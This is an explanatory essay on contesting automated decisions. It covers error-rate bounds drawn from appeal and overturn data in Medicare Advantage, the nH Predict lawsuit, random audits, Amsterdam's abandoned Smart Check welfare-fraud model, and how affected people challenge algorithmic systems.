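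A 2023 review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found no accounts closed solely because of political beliefs, but it relied on what firms reported, and the regulator planned to check the firms' conclusions (Mortgage Solutions, *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs*).

Removing reputational risk from the rules could help customers, because nobody can disprove a vague worry about a bank's image. The change wouldn't help Ines with her motorbike money. A bank could also cite financial crime instead, which would give it stronger grounds for keeping the details secret.

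### Designing a fairer freeze

If the dispute is about one payment, the bank could hold only the €3,000 and let Ines use her wages. If a thief controls her login, the bank has to block the whole account, but it can restore access as soon as she proves her identity, as Bank of America eventually did.

If the bank does freeze everything, it could release money for living expenses. Suppose it released €250 a week for four weeks to each of the 1,089 flagged customers in the earlier example. If all 90 fraudsters took the full amount and the bank recovered none of it, the bank would lose €90,000, or about €90 for each of the 999 honest customers who could go on buying food. A bank that suspects money laundering might need permission from the authorities to release anything.

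Deadlines work better when delay has consequences for the bank. American banks generally have ten business days to investigate an unauthorised payment. They can take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if they first credit the disputed amount to the customer. A similar rule for freezes could require the bank to release the account after ten days unless it persuaded an independent reviewer to extend the freeze. Without that exception, fraudsters could get the money by waiting ten days.

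A bank can give an independent reviewer reasons that it can't safely give Ines. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6055541*, Barclays had closed a woman's account with 62 days' notice and gave the ombudsman its evidence in confidence. The ombudsman found that the bank had acted within its rights, but the customer never learned the reasons, so she couldn't point out any mistakes in them. A reviewer could reduce this problem by asking the customer about the doubtful facts without revealing their source. The reviewer would also have to work quickly. In spring 2026 the ombudsman closed only 51% of cases within three months of starting to investigate, which is too slow for someone who can't reach her wages.

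Finally, every firm that saw a fraud marker should be told when it is corrected, just as the buyers of the false entry about Ines's job should be. Think Money wrongly recorded a fraud marker against a man in 2022 and deleted it only after he complained in August 2025. He received £250 in compensation, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003168*. Deleting a marker doesn't undo earlier refusals, so Cifas could use a log of searches to find the firms that saw it and ask them to reconsider.

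## What do appeal and overturn rates reveal about errors?

The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the original decision. Together they limit how many decisions could have been wrong, but the range is usually wide. For example, the UK's financial ombudsman upheld 36% of complaints about account closures in 2023/24, but very few customers complained, so the figure doesn't show what share of all closures were wrong.

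### How wide the range is

Let a be the appeal rate and o the overturn rate, and assume for now that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Appeals then identify a × o of all adverse decisions as wrong. Nobody has checked the decisions that people didn't appeal. If u is the unknown share of those that were wrong, the share of all adverse decisions that were wrong is:

w = a × o + (1 − a) × u

Since u must lie between 0 and 1:

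a × o ≤ w ≤ a × o + (1 − a)

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, lets them choose a private plan, called Medicare Advantage. The private insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

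Lower bound = 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

Upper bound = 0.093 + 0.885 = 0.978

So between 9.3% and 97.8% of the denials were wrong, or about 380,000 to 4 million. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed, whatever the overturn rate. If insurers had overturned every appeal, the range would have been 11.5% to 100%. At Kaiser, where people appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, the range is 0.8% to 99.2%.

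These figures also combine decisions made by people with decisions that relied on software, so they don't show the error rate of either kind. A 2025 bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they deny using technology such as AI.

### Did insurers start overturning fewer denials?

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) added data for 2025, which insurers had to post on their websites. Large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by insurers, and 43% in plans sold to individuals through the federal insurance marketplace.

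The Medicare Advantage figure is much lower than the earlier 80.7%, but the two may not be comparable. The new figure covers six large insurers with 69% of enrolment and excludes urgent requests. Insurers may also have counted different levels of appeal, because official guidance to combine internal and external reviews seems to have appeared only in early 2026.

Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer's overturn rate by its enrolment. The resulting average can differ greatly from the share of all appeals that succeeded. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, and one overturns 40 of 100 appeals while the other overturns 810 of 900. Together they overturn 85%, but the enrolment-weighted average is 65%. KFF's average could be distorted in a similar way. In 2025 Kaiser overturned 40% of appealed denials and Centene more than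 90%, and Kaiser's members had appealed very rarely the year before.

### Why the overturn rate isn't an error rate

The 80.7% overturn rate would apply to all 4.1 million denials only if people with good and bad cases were equally likely to appeal. The table shows two situations that would both produce KFF's figures for 2024. In each, insurers deny 1,000 requests, patients appeal 115 of the denials, and reviewers correctly overturn 93.

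| | 130 denials wrong | 807 denials wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong denials that patients appeal | 72% | 11.5% |
| Share of correct denials that patients appeal | 2.5% | 11.4% |

The first situation is plausible if doctors recognise bad denials and help patients fight them. But illness, cost and not knowing how to appeal stop people with good cases from appealing, so nobody can tell from the published rates which situation is closer to the truth.

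The bounds allow for any pattern of appeals, but they are valid only if every reversal corrects an error. Some reviewers may have reversed a decision because they received a document that the first decision-maker never saw. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked the paperwork to justify the treatment. Similarly, if Rui, the hospital porter, wins his loan by sending the contract for his promotion, the bank's first decision may have been right given the facts it had. If new documents explained a third of the Medicare Advantage reversals, the lower bound would fall from 9.3% to 6.2%. Those patients would still have waited for care they needed, and an insurer that often lacks the right documents should change what it asks for.

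Reviewers also make mistakes, which affect the overturn rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 appeals, the independent reviewer would overturn 30.5% of the decisions, and the less accurate program with shared blind spots would overturn 12.7%. An operator could therefore appear to make fewer errors by choosing a worse reviewer.

Appeal rules can also affect overturn rates. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent body, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal closely. If so, their higher overturn rate partly reflects better reviewing, and counting it against them would be unfair.

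KFF also counts partial denials as denials and partial reversals as reversals. If an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions, KFF counts a denial. If the patient appeals and gets two more, KFF counts a reversal, although the insurer still refuses the last two. So the 80.7% doesn't mean that patients who appealed got 80.7% of the care they had asked for.

Appeals also don't expose mistakes in a person's favour, because nobody appeals an approval. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, there would be 487,000 errors, more than the number of denials that insurers reversed on appeal. A bank eventually discovers some wrongly approved loans when borrowers default, but nobody may ever notice that a scan was unnecessary.

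### The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time

One overturn rate has become widely cited as an error rate because of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility for most of July, then stopped because it considered further days medically unnecessary, although his physiotherapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced mobility. He appealed and lost. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

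*Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knows that nH Predict, software from its subsidiary naviHealth, "has a 90% error rate". The software predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing them with six million others in a database. The 90% figure comes from a later paragraph, which alleges that more than 90% of denials are reversed, either by the company or by a federal administrative judge. The plaintiffs allege this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they believe something but don't know it first-hand. As Potter explains, the figure refers only to denials that patients challenged.

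The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Its footnote cites a study of the individual insurance marketplaces, which are a different market. KFF's figure for Medicare Advantage in 2024 is more than 50 times higher. But suppose both of the complaint's figures were right:

Lower bound = 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018

Upper bound = 0.0018 + 0.998 = 0.9998

The share of wrong denials could then be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. Lokken's case shows another weakness of the 90% figure. He lost his appeal, so an error rate based on reversals counts his denial as correct, although his family argues it was wrong.

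UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that only doctors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It says care coordinators can approve care but not deny it, and that they use the predictions to plan discharges and help set dates for reviewing whether patients still need to stay.

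If this is accurate, a reversal on appeal corrects a doctor's mistake and can't be counted directly as the software's. The tool could still influence the result, because a prediction of early discharge might lead a coordinator to schedule an early review, giving a doctor an earlier chance to end coverage. The plaintiffs allege a stronger influence, saying that UnitedHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined employees who departed from the predictions.

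The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) left open whether the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but not the tool's data or source code. The remaining claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, which the court could settle without anyone measuring how often the tool is wrong.

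*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026), from the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, using June 2024 data from 19 insurers. According to PALTmed's summary, *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026), the insurers denied 12% of requests, patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those appealed. The American Hospital Association adds that naviHealth processed half of all the requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% at insurers that processed their own. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

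The 97% isn't an error rate for nH Predict either, because UnitedHealth says that care coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before these decisions, and Lokken's complaint is about ending a stay, not refusing admission. But the figures support serious criticism of the denials. The bounds run from 17% to 99%, so at least one in six refusals of admission was wrong, unless many reversals depended on new documents or lenient reviewers. The inspector general drew a similarly limited conclusion, that some patients had been denied care they needed and that the overturn rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed", as quoted in the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

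### Checking a random sample

The direct way to learn how many unappealed decisions were wrong is to re-examine a random sample of them. For HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), auditors selected 250 prior authorisation denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts read the case files, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. The auditors estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* puts the projected total at 1,631 wrong denials that week, or nearly 85,000 a year at the same rate.

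This puts the true figure much closer to the lower bound than the upper one. In 2019, according to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. If 13% were wrong, as in the audit, appeals corrected about half of them at best, and fewer if some reversals relied on new documents. The comparison is rough because the audit covered only large insurers during a single week.

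Auditors also judge decisions against a standard that people can dispute. Some insurers had based denials on their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. The inspector general counted those denials as wrong, but acknowledged that official guidance didn't make clear whether insurers could use such criteria. An audit, like an appeal, can repeat the original mistake if it relies on the same file.

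Suppose Ines's bank refuses 10,000 loans a year. Applicants appeal 1,000 of the refusals and the bank overturns 600, so between 6% and 96% of all the refusals were wrong. Loan officers then pick 400 of the 9,000 unappealed refusals at random, ask those applicants for payslips, and find that 48 of the refusals were wrong.

Wrong share of unappealed refusals: u = 48 / 400 = 0.12

Standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.016

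Wrong share of all refusals: w = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.168

Between about 14% and 20% of all refusals were wrong, allowing two standard errors either way. Checking 400 files has narrowed the range from 90 percentage points to about six. The bank also learns that appeals corrected only 600 of roughly 1,680 wrong refusals, or 36%. Some applicants won't answer, and the bank should count their cases as unknown, because treating silence as evidence that the refusal was right would bring back the original problem. A second sample, of approved loans, would show how often the bank errs in the applicant's favour.

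### Comparing reviewers

In the earlier example, a bank assigns appeals at random, and one officer reverses 2% of refusals while a colleague reverses 15%. This gap also sets a minimum for their average error rate. Because the appeals are assigned at random, the share of refusals that really were wrong, s, should be about the same for both officers. The first officer must then be mistaken in at least |s − 0.02| of his cases and the second in at least |0.15 − s| of hers. These add up to at least 0.13 whatever s is, so the two officers are wrong in at least 6.5% of cases on average.

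The method fails when reviewers receive different cases. In a second report from June 2026, the inspector general found that insurers together overturned 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. An insurer near the top of that range may have generous reviewers, or it may have issued more bad denials. Sending the same files to reviewers at every insurer would separate the two explanations.

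### Finding the other people with the same problem

An overturned decision is most useful to an operator if the reviewer records why it was wrong. The inspector general's auditors sorted wrong denials by cause. Besides applying extra clinical criteria, insurers had asked for more documents when the records in the file were already sufficient. When they wrongly refused to pay for care that patients had already received, the usual causes were staff overlooking a document and software that was programmed incorrectly or out of date. Each cause needs a different remedy. Training staff, for example, won't fix a software error.

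Ines's bank could group its 600 reversals by the false entry, its source and the model version that used it. Suppose 30 of them involve an employment end date that the supplier had inferred from a missing payslip. The bank searches its decision records and finds 240 other refusals that relied on the same inference. It checks 40 of these at random and finds that 28 of the end dates, or 70%, are false, so it can expect about 168 false entries among the 240. It should reopen all 240, because it can't tell which entries are false until it checks them. It can then rerun the old model with the corrected entries to find the people who were refused a loan because of the error.

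The bank needs to check patterns on a fresh sample because some will be coincidences. If it compares overturn rates for 200 employers and investigates any rate so unusual that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, it can expect about ten false alarms even when nothing is wrong. The bank also needs to group the errors from its random audit, since a fault that mainly affects people who never appeal won't appear among the reversals.

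Outsiders can rarely do this kind of analysis. KFF's yearly data don't separate types of care, so nobody could have learned from them that insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials for nursing facilities but fewer than half for rehabilitation. The federal agency that runs Medicare is testing the collection of more detailed figures and intends to require them from 2027. Massachusetts went further in 2025 by making private insurers in the state submit prior authorisation data for each category of service. It then banned prior authorisation for a wide range of services within insurers' networks, including physiotherapy, partly because insurers received many requests for these services and approved most of them.

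### What happens when a low overturn rate is the goal

A manager who has to reduce the overturn rate can make better first decisions, but it is easier to reject more appeals or to refuse mainly people who won't appeal. The majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2024 that a UnitedHealthcare working group had met in December 2022 to explore predicting which denials of care after a hospital stay patients would appeal, and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to find and correct its mistakes, or to identify mistakes it could leave uncorrected because patients were unlikely to appeal. The meeting isn't evidence that UnitedHealthcare did either.

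Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 300 of them wrongly. If 100 of those 300 appeal, along with 50 people the bank refused correctly, accurate reviewers will overturn 100 of 150 decisions, or 67%. Then suppose software identifies the 100 people likely to win their appeals, and the bank approves them before they appeal. Reviewers uphold the refusals in the other 50 appeals, so the overturn rate drops to zero, but 200 of the remaining 900 refusals, or 22%, are still wrong. The 100 people are better off, but someone who looked only at the overturn rate could conclude that the bank had stopped making mistakes.

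The wording of a decision can also make it more likely to be upheld on appeal. In 2019 Humana, another large insurer, changed the templates its reviewers used to communicate decisions. According to the Senate staff, a lead medical director called some of the changes "important for denial purposes" and wanted them to improve the company's ability "to uphold a denial on appeal". Clearer reasons can help a patient contest a denial, but standard wording chosen to survive an appeal can make a weak denial look well founded.

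An operator that wants a target would do better to use the error rate from a random audit, run by people who don't report to the manager being judged. The manager can't improve that rate by discouraging appeals or upholding more of them, because the auditors choose the cases and decide for themselves which decisions were wrong.

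## How can affected people contest a system's design?

If Ines's bank audits its refusals, it will count as wrong only those that break its own rules. Suppose the bank decided to refuse everyone on a temporary contract. Its auditors would count those refusals as correct, and an applicant who appealed could at best win an exception for herself. To change the rule, people have to contest the system's design.

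A bank that puts avoiding defaults above everything else will refuse many people who would have repaid, and an applicant can't change that goal by sending in a payslip. Rui's file is accurate, so he has no error to correct if the model learned from loan officers who were too hard on porters, or if the bank set its threshold too high. Someone who objects to any use of software to pick out suspected fraudsters will get a ruling only on her own case. Some people can't get a ruling at all. If a city investigates a welfare applicant for no good reason and then grants her the benefit, she has no refusal to appeal, even though she waited for her money and may have had an official in her home.

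People can raise all of these objections before launch, when changes are usually cheaper. The table shows the main opportunities in a public agency.

| Stage | What people could challenge | Who can change or stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Whether to automate at all | The politician in charge, or an elected council if it gets a vote |
| Setting goals | What counts as success, and which mistakes matter most | The department that will use the system |
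| Building the model | The past cases it learns from and the facts it uses | The developers and the department |
| Testing | The threshold, and differences between groups | The department |
| Pilot | Whether to try the system on real people | The politician in charge |
| Full launch | Whether the pilot results are good enough | The politician in charge, or an elected council |

A regulator or court may also be able to stop a project that breaks the law. Ines's bank has no elected council, so its managers hold nearly all of this power.

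### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Caseworkers made that choice at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations uncovered no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a Pulitzer Center investigation by journalists from three news organisations, reports that the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

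Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. That scandal involved an algorithm and led the government to resign in 2021. Amsterdam's developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second employee investigated, and a third made the decision.

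The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control, and that it would process too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. The developers removed age and some other variables, and the project continued without the council.

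The developers then tested the first model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by Lighthouse Reports, one of the three news organisations, gives these figures for the first model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
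|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged (17.7 / 13.7 ≈ 1.29), but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes. If one group's applications deserve investigation more often than another's, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen another. The city chose to equalise the second row because needless investigations harm people. This choice is reasonable, but it depends on which harm matters most, and no individual appeal could have settled that.

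The city also tested its caseworkers, which operators rarely do. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. To correct the model, developers gave less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made significant errors, and more weight to such cases among people with Western nationalities. This nearly closed the gap between those groups, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the corrected averages could still hide unfair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background.

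### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to the journalists, investigations mostly increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. This reversed the pattern in the first test.

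Open Research Amsterdam describes the pilot more favourably, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Access to the data doesn't explain the disagreement, because the journalists used figures that the city had calculated at their request. But as Lighthouse Reports notes, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody has a side-by-side comparison of the two.

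The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose the share in the training data was exactly half, the scores were accurate for that data, and 7% of real applications deserved investigation. The chance that an application scoring 0.56 deserved investigation would then be much lower than 56%:

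Odds in the training data = 0.56 / 0.44 ≈ 1.27

Odds among real applicants = 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

Chance among real applicants = 0.096 / 1.096 ≈ 0.09

At the threshold, about ten in every eleven flags would be wrong. The 7% is only a rough guide, because caseworkers make mistakes too. Raising the threshold would have reduced investigations but wouldn't have explained or removed the new bias.

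Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped Smart Check in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications, although the city had found bias in their work too and hadn't corrected it.

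### Did participation or measurement stop it?

The Participation Council got the city to drop age and other variables. It also asked the city to stop the project, but the city continued for another 20 months, until the alderman, Groot Wassink, ended it. The tests had more effect on the project's course than the council did. The first tests led the developers to reweight the data, and Groot Wassink cited the pilot as his reason for ending the project.

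Open Research Amsterdam says that participation played a crucial role and that the final decision on Smart Check reflected the Participation Council's concerns. The decision did reflect the council's concern about bias, but the council's objections to the use of personal data didn't depend on the bias tests. If the pilot had shown equal treatment and better results, the city would probably have kept Smart Check, even though those objections would have been just as strong.

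The two influences are hard to separate completely. In early November, shortly before the alderman's decision, De Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing in part that it hadn't shown that it needed the system. Public criticism may also have made politicians less willing to tolerate an uncertain result. Rotterdam's experience is some evidence that measurement matters. Rotterdam stopped developing an improved welfare risk model after an investigation couldn't rule out bias, according to the Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*.

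### What happens when people say no

Methods of participation differ most when participants oppose the whole project. Co-design workshops work best when participants want what is being designed. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* describes how the city worked with people with mobility impairments on a prototype route planner that adapts to each user's needs. A workshop on how to design a welfare fraud model would have been much less useful to people who thought the city shouldn't build one.

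A citizens' jury hears from experts, discusses a question and makes recommendations. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute asked two juries when AI decisions should come with an explanation. Jurors tended to put accuracy first in medical cases but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator drew on their views for its general guidance, but the juries had no power over any particular system. Because jurors are chosen to reflect the whole population, few of them may depend on the service in question.

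An impact assessment requires the operator to write down a system's likely harms. Amsterdam carried out several for Smart Check, including one on data protection and one on human rights. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, links to the data protection assessment but only names the human rights one. It also claims that the model was more accurate than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, but the journalists' findings from the pilot contradict this. The entry gives an email address but doesn't describe any way for an objection to delay the pilot. An operator could give people a real opportunity to object by publishing the assessment as a draft and answering every objection in writing before launch. Canada's impact questionnaire would also be more useful to objectors if they could dispute a department's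 answers before the system launches.

An advisory council can tell a city to stop, as Amsterdam's did, but the city can ignore it. National governments sometimes overrule official advisers too. From 2014 the Dutch government used SyRI, a secret system that combined databases to find possible welfare fraud, despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation. Civil rights activists then challenged the system in court and won in 2020 (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*).

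Some American cities require elected politicians to vote on surveillance technology before city departments adopt it. San Francisco passed an ordinance in 2019 that required departments to get approval from the elected Board of Supervisors. In 2022 the supervisors voted 7 to 4 to let police watch live footage from private cameras in some circumstances, for a trial period. Civil liberties groups had objected, but residents could see who had voted for the plan. Voters loosened the ordinance for the police in 2024. Amsterdam's city council had no such vote on Smart Check, and learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

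### Consultation without power

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns against "participation-washing", in which organisations involve people mainly to make a project look legitimate. When cities require workshops before approving a building project, for example, experts may hold the workshop and disregard what people say. The paper distinguishes short consultations from long-term partnerships that aim at justice. It also notes that people who label data, or whose clicks train a model, already take part through their work, often without consent or pay. Another problem is that companies sell the same software in new places without anyone consulting the people it affects there.

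*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and drew on interviews with 12 of the researchers who wrote them. Most projects asked people for input on specific details but left the key decisions to the designers. Researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Some used other people or software to represent those affected. A language model that imitates a welfare recipient might produce useful comments on the wording of a form, but a wrongful investigation would not harm it as it would a real recipient.

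Delgado and colleagues suggest asking why a project needs participation, what is open to discussion, who is involved and how they take part. For Smart Check, the list of variables was open to discussion, but the decision to build the system apparently was not. Consultation can also improve a product without giving anyone more power. *Power to the People?* (2022) makes this point about American companies that involved office workers in designing office technology in the 1970s and 1980s.

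Defenders of consultation can reply that it improved Smart Check, since the developers removed variables that the Participation Council considered discriminatory. They can also argue that an unelected committee shouldn't have a veto over public policy. The project manager doubted that the council would have supported Smart Check, whatever its design. In October 2023, Amsterdam's executive argued more broadly that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable, citing the cars that check parking payments (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

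Another reply is that rejecting software doesn't make the existing process fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had returned to a process with biases of its own. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed and said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. She thought the city should have worked on other problems instead, such as the rising cost of living and the city's own distrust of welfare recipients.

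The argument against a veto is good if elected politicians make the decision instead. In Amsterdam, officials had worked on Smart Check for years before the city council heard of it. In 2022, the city could have given the city council the Participation Council's letter and a written reply, and asked it to vote. This would have kept the decision with elected politicians and required them to take a position on the objections before the city spent more money.

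### Who speaks for those affected, and who pays them

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that set up the Participation Council, reserved at least a third of the seats for welfare clients speaking for themselves. The rest went to organisations that represent clients, with no more than one seat each. Organisations bring experience and may find it easier to criticise the city, while individuals know what an investigation feels like. The ordinance required the city to consider the council's advice and to make sure that clients didn't suffer for having been members. Individual cases were outside the council's remit, because people could use complaints and appeals for those.

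The council normally had four weeks to give advice when the city asked for it, and could extend this once by up to four more. That is little time for people who first have to learn how a risk model works. Members received only a capped expense allowance, while Deloitte received €35,000 for its work on Smart Check. Sloane and colleagues argue that organisations should treat participation as work, ask for consent and offer compensation. But a proper fee could reduce welfare recipients' benefits. A city might need an exemption from national rules, or it could pay for an independent expert chosen by the participants.

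Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the arrangement wasn't working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members. The city's executive chose the first members. The new council gets more help from city staff, who explain policy and can draft its advice. But the ordinance drops the explicit protection against reprisals and bars members of the old council from joining. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes every old member who argued with the city over Smart Check.

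### Contesting a system from outside

People who had no say before launch can still protest, sue or go to the press. Pi and colleagues studied how such disputes develop. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results, and added cases from news reports and two earlier studies. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when they learned nothing new from further ones. In the final set of 43 disputes, the organisations responded in six main ways.

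| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada said its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours of home care, although nearly half had lost many. |
| Restrict challenges | The face recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York. |
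| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust". |
| Keep information secret | Houston teachers at first couldn't examine the model that rated them, because it was proprietary. |
| Make small concessions or delay | Amazon continued a disputed practice while it appealed against a fine. |

Some of these responses may be justified, since an algorithm can be better than the alternative and a company can be right that somebody else caused the harm. The list is most useful for helping challengers prepare. If they expect a company to deny responsibility, for example, they can find out early who built, bought and used the system.

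Pi and colleagues identified five factors that influenced the results. Challengers did better if they could trace a concrete harm to a particular organisation, and if they formed coalitions that attracted attention. Their success also depended on how much a change would cost the organisation and whether it had an alternative, and on whether a court or regulator could enforce the result. The fifth factor was how challengers framed the problem. The Houston teachers, like the plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, argued about fair procedure, so they didn't have to win a technical debate about accuracy.

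A challenge that is strong in one respect can still fail because it is weak in another. UK students got the exam-grading algorithm withdrawn in 2020, the year it was used, because the harm was obvious and the government could use teachers' assessments instead. Amsterdam also had an alternative to Smart Check, since its caseworkers could take over again as soon as the pilot ended. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI over well-documented violations, but the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

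Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so they were more likely to find disputes that reached the courts or the news. They probably missed complaints that an organisation settled privately or that people abandoned after an unhelpful reply. One of the two earlier studies they drew on examined decisions to discontinue algorithms, which probably gave them more successes than a random sample would have. They also derived the five factors from the same cases they used to illustrate them. A better test would be to take every system in a public register, including those nobody wrote about, and find out who had objected to each one and how the operator responded.
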